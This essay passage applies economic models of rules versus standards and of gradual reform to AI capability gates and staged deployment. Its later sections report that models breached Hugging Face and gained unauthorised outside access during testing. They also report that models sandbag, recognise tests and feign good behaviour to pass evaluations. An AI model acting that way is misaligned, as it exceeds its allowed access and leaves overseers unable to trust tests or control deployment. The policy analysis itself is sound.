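OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is set in advance, but much of its meaning is left to be decided later. Lawyers would call it a standard, and would call a required score on a named test a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard to a case decides what it requires afterwards. A gate that uses a standard therefore defers part of the decision.

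Kaplow finds that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. Rules also guide conduct better when people can easily find out what they require. If a rule costs 10 more to write than a standard and saves 2 each time someone applies it, it breaks even after five uses. Protection of model weights, which a company must maintain every day, is a good candidate for a detailed rule. A threshold that only one or two models may ever cross is a weaker candidate, unless vagueness would be especially dangerous when a model crosses it.

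Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments regulate frontier AI mostly through high-level principles at first and move towards specific rules over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, which on its own would favour firmer rules, so they recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties. But they assume that regulators lack expertise and information, so the approach depends on how quickly governments build the capacity for oversight. If governments don't build it, developers will largely decide what the principles mean.

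No government can write a rule that covers every case. Halac and Yared, who extend the commitment model to shocks that persist over time, make this point about fiscal constitutions. Britain's Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. Fischer recounts that the Bank broke the limit in several crises in order to lend freely, and that Parliament typically passed an act afterwards to protect it from the legal consequences. Keeping the limit would have done the most damage at those times. The commitment still had some force, since the Bank kept its notes convertible into gold at a fixed price for most of the period.

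### Comparing two kinds of mistake

Whether to commit depends on whether a later misjudgement or a badly specified rule is likely to do more harm. In the example with three test results, pressure leads the developer to release after a doubtful result, at an average loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. If the chance of such pressure is *π*, the expected loss from deciding later is 8*π*.

A badly written gate might block some systems that get a clean result. If it blocks a share *e* of them for good, the expected loss is 56*e*. The gate is better when:

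8*π* > 56*e* + the extra cost of writing the gate now

If pressure is certain and writing the gate takes no extra resources, the gate can wrongly block up to one clean system in seven and still be better than deferral. If there is a 50% chance of pressure, the limit is one in fourteen. A gate that misses some doubtful systems prevents less of the loss, so the left side shrinks in proportion. Any gain from letting other people prepare or rely on the promise also belongs on the left side.

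Pressure changes the decision only when the evidence is borderline. The developer should release if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, but under pressure it releases if the chance is below 40 percent. Deferring the decision therefore carries little risk if test results are expected to be clearly reassuring or alarming, but much more if they are expected to put the chance of harm between those two figures, especially if nobody can withdraw the system afterwards.

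The result also depends on what happens to a system that the gate blocks by mistake. If a retest clears it one period later, the mistake loses a tenth of the system's value instead of all of it. If pressure is certain, the gate would then be worth having even if it wrongly delayed every clean system once, since the loss would be 5.6 with the gate and 8 without it. Retesting quickly may therefore matter more than getting the threshold exactly right.

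When outsiders bear most of the harm, *π* is always 1, because the developer will release after a doubtful result whether or not it is under pressure. A regulator can then accept a cruder rule than a developer would choose for itself.

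## Gradual reform: how one step changes what can be decided next

In the examples so far, an early stage mostly changed what the decision-maker knew. It can also change who wants the next stage and how hard it is to go back. Economists studied these effects after 1989, when governments across Eastern Europe began replacing central planning with markets. In their work, deferral means that a government carries out one reform and leaves the next one undecided.

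Supporters of "shock therapy", or the "big bang", wanted governments to free prices, open trade and sell state firms almost at once. Gradualists wanted to make these changes piece by piece. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, recall that the International Monetary Fund sometimes made speed a condition of its loans. Poland freed prices in January 1990 and later grew well. Russia followed in 1992, and Romani (2023) cites an estimate that its output fell by 39 percent by 1996. China reformed gradually and boomed. These comparisons prove little, partly because the countries started from such different positions and partly because the labels are loose. Poland, the model of shock therapy, took years to privatise its large firms. According to Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, both camps wanted to make reform irreversible. Supporters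 of shock therapy hoped to move too fast for the next government to undo the changes, while gradualists hoped to build support for further reform at every stage.

### Two reforms that need each other

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) presents the standard model of this choice. A government has two reforms that work properly only together, such as freeing prices and giving firms a reason to seek profit. Nobody knows whether the package suits the country. The government can introduce both reforms now, or introduce one, observe the result, and then decide about the other.

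Grigoriadis, in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides, gives the model in equations. It has three main assumptions:

- The result of one reform carries news about the whole package.
- The government can undo what it has done, at a cost that depends on whether it has introduced one reform or both.
- Living with half the package is worse than paying to undo it, so after the first reform the government must either go on or go back.

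Going step by step is better when:

δ × *P* × (*L* − *c*) > (1 − δ) × *B* + (1 − δ) × *H*

*P* is the chance that the first reform brings bad news, *L* is the expected loss from continuing anyway, and *c* is the cost of undoing the first reform, so the left side is the option value of turning back early. On the right, *B* is the value of doing everything at once, which a government that reforms gradually gets one period late, and *H* is the loss from having only half the package in place. The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 received next period.

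Suppose the package has a 70 percent chance of working. Keeping all of it permanently is worth 100 if it works and −100 if it doesn't, while keeping only half of it permanently is worth −20. Undoing both reforms subtracts 50, and undoing only the first subtracts 10. One period accounts for a tenth of the value of the whole future, so δ is 0.9. After the first reform, the country knows for certain whether the package works.

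If the government does everything at once and the package fails, the country suffers for one period and then pays to undo both reforms, a loss of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. The two strategies are then worth:

- all at once: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 55 = 53.5
- step by step: −0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10) = 58.3

Turning back early adds 12.15, while delay takes away 5.35 and the period with half a package takes away 2. That leaves a gain of 4.8, which is small enough for a change in any of the assumptions to reverse it:

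| Change from this case | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Undoing both reforms costs only 10 | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| The first reform reveals nothing | 53.5 | 46.2 |
| Half a package would cost 100 instead of 20 | 53.5 | 50.3 |
| The package has a 90 percent chance of working | 84.5 | 78.1 |

The gradual strategy can win with a less reliable signal, but only if the first reform exposes at least about 60 percent of the packages that would fail.

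### Starting, ordering and investing

One of three conclusions Dewatripont and Roland draw from their model is that gradual packages may be easier to start. In the example, doing everything at once is better than doing nothing only if the package has at least a 35 percent chance of working. Going step by step is worth trying if that chance is at least about 11 percent, because the country can back out with little loss. Above 79 percent, the government should do everything at once rather than experiment.

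A government may not know a reform's odds of success. Erbas (2002), in *Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, argues that this is normal for reformers because large reforms are too rare to supply reliable probabilities. Erbas calls this ambiguity, and finds that deferring some reforms may be worthwhile if they aren't certain to succeed and if waiting costs no more than reversal would. Suppose the government in the example knows only that the chance of success is between 40 and 90 percent. Going step by step is worse by 6.4 at 90 percent but better by 21.6 at 40 percent. A government that worries mainly about the low end of the range should go gradually, though one facing hyperinflation might find that waiting costs far more than this.

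Another conclusion is that reforms should be ordered so that each step creates supporters for the next. Suppose most voters will lose 6 when the government closes loss-making factories, and will gain either 10 or nothing, with equal chances, when it opens trade. On average the package is worth −1 to them, so they reject it. If trade comes first, they can see its result before deciding on the closures. If they gain 10, they will accept the closures, for a net gain of 4, as long as refusing would undo the whole package. If they gain nothing, they reverse the trade opening and lose, say, 1. Ignoring the delay, this plan is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to them. The reverse order would fail because voters would learn nothing about trade from the closures.

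The last conclusion is that gradual reform may attract more private investment. If a whole package of reforms arrives at once with a 30 percent chance of failing, an investor has good reason to wait. In a gradual programme, the second reform goes ahead only after the first has gone well, so its arrival reassures investors and they have less to gain by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) emphasised that this investment then makes the reforms harder to reverse.

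In this model the government defers its decision on the second reform and never commits to a rule for it. Deferral works because the government's aims stay the same. Voters and interest groups may be less consistent.

### Why voters reject reforms that would help most of them

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that a majority can vote against a reform even though everyone knows that a majority will gain from it. In their example, 40 percent of people work in an industry sure to benefit from freer trade, and the other 60 percent work in protected industries. A third of those in protected industries will move into the growing industry and gain, and the rest will lose, but nobody knows who is in which group. Each gain and each loss is 0.2.

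In total, 60 percent of the population gains. But each protected worker has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an average loss of about 0.07. The protected workers, who are the majority, all vote no because of this expected loss, not because they are irrational or especially afraid of risk.

In a second example, voters make the opposite mistake. Nine in ten expect a small gain, so they approve a reform that then harms 70 percent of the population. They find out and can repeal it, but voters who reject a good reform learn nothing from doing so and reject it again next time. Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reform, then became its strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it.

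In a reply with the same main title, *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone (2001) doubts that uncertainty generally favours the status quo. Once a reform is in force, the old industry pays relatively less, so some workers move to the growing one even though they would have voted no had they known their own prospects. They then vote to keep the reform. A policy can therefore survive a second vote even if a fully informed electorate would not have adopted it.

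A government can also overcome the resistance by reforming one industry at a time, an idea that Sturzenegger (2026), in *Front-Loaded Stabilizations*, credits to the economist Wei. Suppose exporters make up 40 percent of voters and two protected industries 30 percent each. A proposal to expose both industries to competition loses 60 to 40, but a proposal to expose only one wins 70 to 30. The next year, the exporters and the voters in the industry that has already lost its protection vote to expose the other.

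This technique may help pass a good reform, but it works for bad ones too. *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991) shows that a government that controls the agenda can win majority votes for plans that hurt the majority over time. The government does this by threatening to form a different majority for the next proposal.

Early success doesn't reliably build support either. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Learning Dynamics and Support for Economic Reforms*, point out that if the number of losers is fixed, each early winner makes the people still waiting more likely to lose. Suppose 68 people in 100 will gain from a reform and 32 will lose the same amount. After 36 have gained and nobody has lost, the remaining 64 have an even chance of gaining. After one more success, the 63 still waiting are more likely to lose than gain, so a majority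 turns against the reform.

Willems (2012), in *Essays on optimal experimentation*, offers this explanation for cases like Slovakia, where a reforming government lost the 2006 election although growth had reached 6.3 percent and unemployment had nearly halved in four years. Voters have many reasons to throw out a government, so a single election is weak evidence. The effect also shrinks if voters don't know how many people will lose, because early success then suggests fewer losers than they feared. The effect is strongest when voters suspect the government of putting the winners first, which is what a government following the advice about building support would do. China reformed region by region, which Willems thinks can avoid the problem, presumably because each region contains its own winners and losers.

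### When the winners of one step block the next

*Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints* (Martinelli and Tommasi, 1997) argues against gradualism. It studies a country in deadlock, where organised groups can veto reforms that hurt them and the government can't bind itself to a plan. In those conditions, only far-reaching reform has any chance of success, even if it is quite costly.

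Suppose manufacturers have a protective tariff and truckers have a monopoly on road haulage. Each privilege is worth 10 to the group that holds it and costs the other group 15.

| | Manufacturers | Truckers |
|---|---|---|
| End the tariff only | −10 | +15 |
| End the monopoly only | +15 | −10 |
| End both | +5 | +5 |

Both groups would be better off if both privileges ended. But if the tariff goes first, the truckers already have their 15 and will veto ending their own monopoly. The manufacturers foresee this and veto the first step, so nothing changes. The gradual plan is time-inconsistent because the truckers would promise to give up their monopoly later but would not want to keep the promise. If the government offers only the whole package, both groups accept it, even if the sudden change costs each of them 4.

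Martinelli and Tommasi disagree with Dewatripont and Roland mainly about how bad it is to stop halfway. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, half a package is so bad that everyone would rather go on or go back, which pushes a promising reform to completion. The truckers, however, do best if reform stops halfway. Before choosing a sequence, a government should therefore ask who would be happy to stop after each step and whether they have the power to stop it there.

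A binding promise would also solve the problem, since the manufacturers could then safely go first. Tommasi's views have moved in that direction. In *The Political Economy of Reform 3.0*, a talk looking back over 35 years of such work, Tommasi (2025) advises reformers to build institutions that let rival groups trust each other's promises, and not to hope for one heroic fix.

Sturzenegger, Argentina's deregulation minister, still prefers speed and rejects a premise that many of these models share. The minister thinks reform takes privileges from a few organised groups and quickly benefits almost everyone else, so there is little pain to spread out. After the government ended rent controls, the supply of rental homes rose by about 300 percent within weeks and real rents fell by about 30 percent. Speed also gave opponents little time to organise, and losing their privileges left them with less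 money to fight reform.

This is a participant's account of a programme only two years old, in a country where prices had been rising by 25 percent a month. The case fits Dewatripont and Roland's model better than Sturzenegger suggests, because their model also favours doing everything at once when delay is very harmful and reformers are confident of the result. It supports haste much less when nobody knows whether the package works.

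### What happened in the transition countries

Merlevede and Schoors tested these ideas on 25 countries that had left central planning. They measured reform with an index from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which runs from 1 for a planned economy to 4.3 for a full market economy. Because growth, reform and foreign investment affect one another, they estimated the three together using 253 yearly observations.

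A one-point rise in the index was associated with growth about 12 percentage points lower in the same year, though the margin of error includes zero. Each point a country had already gained added about 3 percentage points to growth in every later year, partly by attracting foreign investment. Reversing reforms reduced growth, especially in countries that had already reformed a lot.

They then used the estimates to simulate an average country under two strategies. The fast one reaches a full market economy in the fourth year and the gradual one in the ninth. Without a political reversal, output under the fast strategy is lower at first but overtakes output under the gradual one in the fifth year. If a reversal in the third year sends the index back to 2, the fast reformer loses so much that it still hasn't caught up with the gradual one by the ninth.

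The choice therefore depends on how likely a reversal is. These are the lowest probabilities at which the gradual strategy is better:

| What the government cares about | Reversal in year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the end of the transition | 52% | 41% | 43% |
| Total output along the way | 29% | 26% | 31% |
| Total output, with later years discounted | 24% | 22% | 28% |

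Reversals occurred in 12 of the 25 countries, so Merlevede and Schoors conclude that the average country had good reason to go slowly. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because the 12 include every country that had a reversal at any time, while each figure in the table refers to one large reversal in a particular year.

The simulation also assumes that both strategies are equally likely to be reversed, which the two camps disputed. Shock therapists believed that speed made reform harder to undo. If they were right, a government should compare, say, a 20 percent risk of reversal under the fast strategy with a 40 percent risk under the gradual one, and the table can't settle that choice. The results do support the narrower claim that a country has more to lose from a reversal when it has reformed further.

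### What carries over to staged AI deployment

Economists built these models for tariffs and state-owned factories, so applying them to AI is an inference from theory. In that application, a limited release would be the first reform, and a wide release or a more capable model would be the second.

Some of the conditions for going step by step are easier to meet for AI than they were for Eastern Europe. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from a hundred organisations more easily than from a hundred million people. A limited release also usually earns something, so the interim loss may be small or absent. The information condition is harder to meet. The first stage probably reveals a good deal about the next if the next stage offers the same model to more people, but a year without incidents may reveal very little about a much more capable model. In the numerical example, a first step that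 reveals nothing makes the gradual strategy worse.

A developer can comfortably stop at a partial deployment. This is useful if the evidence is worrying, but it also creates the problem Martinelli and Tommasi describe, in which those who benefit from an early step resist the next one. A security firm with early access to a powerful hacking model has an advantage over its competitors and may argue, perhaps sincerely, that wider release is too dangerous.

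A plan to release now and add safeguards later is more worrying. The developer earns revenue from the first step and pays for the second, and many users would rather keep the model without restrictions. Like the truckers, both have reason to oppose the second step. A government that allows deployment now and promises strict rules later creates the same incentives across the industry. Martinelli and Tommasi's remedy is to join the two steps so that nobody can take one without the other. A gate does this on a small scale by making the safeguards a condition of release. Deployment can still be gradual, with each stage combining a release and its safeguards.

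Early users and investors also come to support the next release. Customers rebuild their software around a model, workers learn to rely on it, and shareholders pay for growth that requires wider deployment. Gradualists in Eastern Europe saw such support as a reason to proceed in steps. A developer still testing whether its model is safe should be warier of such support, because it grows with use whether or not the evidence of safety is good. Ciccone's argument also applies here. People who have adapted to a system will defend it even if they would have rejected it beforehand, so a deployed model's popularity is poor evidence that releasing it was right.

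This support makes it harder to turn back. In the numerical example, undoing the first step costs 10. If dependence on that step raised the figure above about 28, going step by step would no longer be better than doing everything at once. A developer can keep the figure down by signing short contracts, keeping the previous model available and telling users in advance that access may end. But customers who expect to lose access will invest less, so the developer may learn less from them. A published gate could ease this conflict, because customers would know which findings would end their access, whereas under pure deferral they can only guess.

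Van Wijnbergen and Willems's argument applies better to jobs than to safety. If people believe that AI will cost a fixed share of workers their livelihoods, good news from the first occupations to adopt it may alarm everyone else, because more of the expected losses would then fall on them. The number of dangerous faults in a model isn't fixed in this way. If the first users find none, that is mildly reassuring for later users, at least if the first users would have run into any that existed.

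### Where the analogy fails

A government that abandons a reform returns to roughly the old prices and rules, but a developer that withdraws a model may have no status quo to return to. Attackers keep what they have learned, other companies have seen what is possible, and users may have lost skills they stopped practising. Any damage that withdrawal can't repair is part of the cost of undoing the first step and counts towards the same limit of 28.

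Holding back doesn't preserve the status quo either. The voters Fernandez and Rodrik describe can reject a reform every year and the economy stays the same, but a developer that declines to release a model will see rivals release theirs, and may lose the customers and influence it was trying to keep.

The people who decide are different too. Fernandez and Rodrik were concerned about reforms that would benefit most people but could never win a first vote. A developer needs no majority to begin, and many of those who might be harmed have no vote at any stage. So the easier start that gradual packages offer is a doubtful advantage for AI. It helps if caution is holding back a useful system, but it does harm if a company can gain acceptance for each small release when the public would have refused the whole series.

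Reformers and AI developers differ most in what they want from the early stages. Reformers had usually decided that a market economy was the right goal, and they wanted each step to make it harder to turn back. A developer that stages deployment because it doesn't know whether its model is safe needs to be able to turn back easily until it finds out. It should therefore set the test for the next stage before the first users arrive, while nobody yet depends on the result.

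## The argument for capability gates, premise by premise

Setting a test in advance helps only if someone can decide what to test for and what should follow from the result. The usual proposal for AI is an if-then commitment, which in Karnofsky's general form allows no ability X without safeguards Y. Karnofsky made the case for such commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A year earlier, supporters of a "conditional pause" had made a similar case for regulation. Under their proposal, a developer whose system crossed a danger threshold in standard tests would have to stop improving it, and could resume only after showing that the danger was under control.

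The argument has four premises:

1. Developers need to hold back only above some level of ability.
2. Tests can detect that ability in time.
3. Developers can name the necessary safeguards in advance.
4. People will agree now to conditions that they would refuse as an immediate stop.

If all four premises are true, gates let harmless systems through, unlike a general halt, and lead people to start work on tests and safeguards early, which deferral may not. Supporters of the conditional pause added that a later pause would be more useful than an immediate one, because safety researchers would have stronger models to study and clearer evidence of danger would make governments willing to keep the pause in place for longer. They accepted that an immediate ban is easier to explain and harder to game.

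### Restraint only above some ability

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) reserves gates for abilities that could plausibly cause harm, are difficult to safeguard against, and might arrive fairly soon. They must also carry a real chance of a catastrophe causing over $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of one causing over $10 billion. AI-aided fraud probably doesn't qualify, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents.

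The provisional list has six abilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making one, and helping a state with moderate resources build far worse ones. Two concern hacking: strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of unknown software flaws. The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. Karnofsky accepts in his primer that harms which build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting to them, so the first premise covers only part of what people worry about.

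Even for these abilities, a gate at release comes too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that models OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, and that Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development, but only for models at the Critical level. The models that breached Hugging Face were below that level, since the first model OpenAI placed there was Astra, which took no part in the breach.

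Supporters of conditional pauses had considered this danger in 2023. They expected a model to cross a low threshold long before it could escape during a test, and suggested stopping once a model passed about 10 of 12 tasks that test whether AI can copy itself and keep running without help. The breach doesn't prove them wrong, since the models involved might have crossed such a threshold earlier, but it does count against setting the threshold high.

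OpenAI responded by starting protections at a lower level of ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had classed as High. Staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. After another incident in September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

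These changes complicate the first premise without refuting it. There may still be a level of ability below which nobody needs to hold back, but that level can be lower for training than for release, so a developer has to find both levels.

### Whether tests detect the ability in time

Most tests are easier than the dangerous task they stand for. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, this might require a model to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of similar difficulty. Developers can then design cheaper tests around steps that a model must manage to pass the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could offer reassurance, so the developer should act as though the model may well have the dangerous ability.

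By 2026, models were passing many of the cheaper tests. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50 percent.

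Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. When Anthropic questioned them further, four agreed that the model fell short and the fifth never answered directly. METR objected that people may feel pressure to give a safer answer in a follow-up conversation, and that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a field of research. The evidence from public use is learning by doing, and it came only after release, so it couldn't have informed the decision at the gate.

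Later judgements were closer. In June 2026, Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model below the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the danger posed by misaligned models from very low to low, because incidents during cyber tests had left it less certain.

Hacking tests give firmer results, but they need many attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30 percent, a tester who made five attempts would have a 17 percent chance of seeing no successes.

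Evaluators also have to match a score to the wording of a threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of medium ones, 39 percent of hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on the hard tier than on the medium one, so even the difficulty ranking is uncertain. The definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a percentage can't determine how many systems count as "many". On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out that Astra met the definition. It took more than three further weeks to conclude that Astra did, and the early controls made that delay less dangerous.

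A more serious worry is that a model may deliberately underperform. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen describe the worst case in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, where a system with unacceptable aims feigns good behaviour to pass its tests.

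Developers have a partial answer for tests of ability. They can retrain the model to do its best on the task and have several teams compete to get the highest score out of it. They could also pay outside auditors according to how much ability each one draws out. Tests of good behaviour are more vulnerable, because a model might behave well only while it is being tested. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on such tests, which shows that they can detect some problems, but only those a model didn't hide.

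### What a fallible test is worth

Even an unreliable test can improve the decision a lot. In the base example, a safe system is worth 100, a harmful one loses 300, the chance of harm is 20 percent, and waiting a period for the result reduces any later gain or loss by a tenth. Suppose the test misses 20 percent of harmful systems and fails 10 percent of safe ones.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
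|---|---|---|
| System is safe | 72% | 8% |
| System is harmful | 4% | 16% |

If the developer releases only systems that pass, the gate is worth 0.9 × (0.72 × 100 − 0.04 × 300) = 54. This is less than the 72 from learning the truth for certain but much more than the 20 from releasing at once. A pass reduces the chance of harm from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

Now suppose the test misses more of the harmful systems. Each extra percentage point missed lowers the gate's value by 0.54, so the gate remains better than immediate release until the test misses about 83 percent of them. If the test misses them all, the gate is worth only 10.8, less than the 18 from waiting and learning nothing, because the test still blocks some safe systems. A pass would then slightly raise the estimated chance of harm, to 22 percent.

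The second premise is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, as long as the alternative is to release without a test. It is much harder to defend if the possible loss is far larger. If the loss is above 1,800 instead of 300, the harm from the 4 percent of systems that are harmful but pass the test outweighs the benefit of all the safe ones, and the developer would do better never to release. Karnofsky concedes something close to this in his primer when he says that people who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough. They and the supporters of gates may disagree mostly about the size of the loss, even when they argue about the quality of the tests.

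### Safeguards that nobody has built yet

Safeguards that are easy to adopt don't need a gate, because a developer can add them as soon as a risk looks plausible. Karnofsky names three safeguards that take long preparation: reliably stopping users from getting dangerous help, protecting a model's weights from determined thieves, and making sure a model doesn't seek power against its developer's wishes. The case for committing early is strongest for these safeguards, but they are also the hardest to specify.

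The early frameworks show the difficulty. When Karnofsky wrote the primer, Google DeepMind had listed capability levels and a range of safeguards but planned to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no safeguards ready for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* discusses the problem for security against the strongest attackers, where a government might step in before a company could finish the work.

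One reply is that a gate can specify the result that safeguards must achieve and leave the method open. In the primer's example, a developer may deploy a model that could coach someone in making a weapon only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. An outside team tries to break the protections and certifies them only if it can't. In the meantime, the developer can invent better methods without weakening the requirement. Some safeguards are also useful against several dangers. Protecting the model's weights, for instance, is worthwhile whether the first dangerous model is good at biology or at hacking.

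Naming the required result doesn't help if nobody can achieve it, because the gate then becomes an indefinite halt and the developer has a strong reason not to find that it applies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its gates. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that the threshold had been reached.

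Requiring an impossible safeguard can thus bias the test as well. When a company could meet a requirement with a great deal of work, its engineers have a target and its managers have a reason to hire. But if it has no hope of meeting the requirement, everyone involved has a reason to interpret the evidence as showing that the model is below the threshold. This suggests that the company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a model has crossed the far threshold. The threshold itself may still be right, since a system may be too dangerous to build even if nobody knows how to make it safe.

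### Whether agreement lasts

Karnofsky's primer presents if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous abilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who doubt that such abilities will ever arrive give up little beyond the effort of testing. Supporters of the conditional pause similarly argued that it required nobody to stop something they were already doing.

This kind of agreement is easy to reach because the two sides expect different things to happen. Suppose a sceptical company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model will cross the threshold, and the company would lose 500 units if it had to stop. Its expected loss from signing is 10 units. If a model does cross the threshold, the company stands to lose the full 500, so it has a strong reason to dispute the test.

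The evidence about a model's risk will often be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. People who agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system can still disagree about what to do when neither case is convincing. A commitment therefore has to settle whether the developer must show that a model is safe or somebody else must show that it isn't.

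One way to check the fourth premise is to consider what developers would have promised if they had written if-then commitments in 2020. Many might have agreed to stop if a model seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour, since both sounded remote. Models have since done such things in experiments. Nobody knew for sure which safeguards were appropriate, so a developer that kept the promise would have stopped until safety researchers agreed on some and the developer had put them in place. In practice, developers carried on, and OpenAI's general halts to training in 2026 lasted days or weeks.

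The example seems to weaken one of the premises whether or not the promise would have been a good one. If it would have been right, developers would have broken it anyway, so agreement in principle is worth little. If it would have been too crude, stopping work over odd behaviour in models too weak to do much damage, developers might have been right to break it, but the example would then be evidence against anyone's ability to write good conditions years ahead.

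The exercise is flawed because whoever runs it picks the conditions already knowing which ones models have met. A real promise with penalties might also have changed what developers built, and they could have refined the wording as they learned more. The exercise is probably more useful for promises whose conditions no model has met yet. A developer can ask, for each condition it has published, whether it would really stop if a model met that condition next month. If it wouldn't, it should rewrite the condition now, before any model's release depends on it.

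Agreement in principle had spread by late 2026. In September, OpenAI said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports a more specific proposal from 30 November, under which leading developers would adopt a common set of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, they would have to show that they could monitor a system's behaviour well enough. This is still a proposal, but it goes further than most companies would have gone in 2023. Some people reject even the principle. CBS News reports that President Trump has called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

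### The temptation after a failed test

In the base example, a firm that fully accepts a failed test result can still expect to gain by abandoning the gate and releasing the system. Two thirds of the systems that fail the test are harmful. The expected value to society of releasing one of them is ⅓ × 100 − ⅔ × 300, a loss of about 167. A firm that keeps the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm expects ⅓ × 100 − ⅔ × 30, a gain of about 13.

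| Share of failed systems that the developer releases anyway | Value of the gate to society |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Half | 36 |
| All | 18 |

A developer that overrides every failure ends up with 18, the same as one that waits and learns nothing, and slightly worse than if it had released immediately. But a gate still beats immediate release if the developer overrides fewer than about 94 percent of failures, assuming it is equally likely to override failures of safe and harmful systems.

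In this example, any firm that bears less than a sixth of the harm will want to release after a failed test. A penalty of just over 13 would stop a firm that bears a tenth of the harm, preventing a loss of 167. But the firm will allow for the chance of not being caught, so if outsiders discover only one override in four, the penalty has to exceed 53. Because the firm does better without the gate, someone outside it will probably have to impose the penalty.

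A third of the systems that fail the test are safe, so some overrides are correct. Releasing all of the safe ones would add 7.2 to the value of the gate, while releasing all of the harmful ones would subtract 43.2. An override power therefore helps only if its holder releases safe systems at more than six times the rate of harmful ones. Someone who releases half of the safe systems, for example, can release at most about 8 percent of the harmful ones before the overrides do more harm than good. An expert with new evidence might be that accurate, but a manager who has only the failed test and a launch date probably can't be.

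### How to design a gate that holds

A gate that closes when a model is near a dangerous ability leaves a safety margin, which has to cover the time needed to build safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* shows how quickly an estimate of that margin can go out of date. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If safeguards take a year to build, task lengths would grow almost threefold over that year on the first estimate and almost sixfold on the second, so a developer that chose its margin in November would have needed to double it three months later.

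Wider margins also stop more safe systems. Suppose a cautious test misses only 5 percent of harmful systems but fails 30 percent of safe ones. Used alone, it is worth 47.7, less than the original test's 54. But if a slower, fully accurate test can clear those safe systems one period later, the two tests together are worth about 67. Using the original test followed by the slow test would be worth about 60, and using the slow test alone on every system would be worth about 65. A cautious threshold therefore works best with a reliable way to clear the safe systems it stops, which is a good reason to develop limit evals before anyone needs them.

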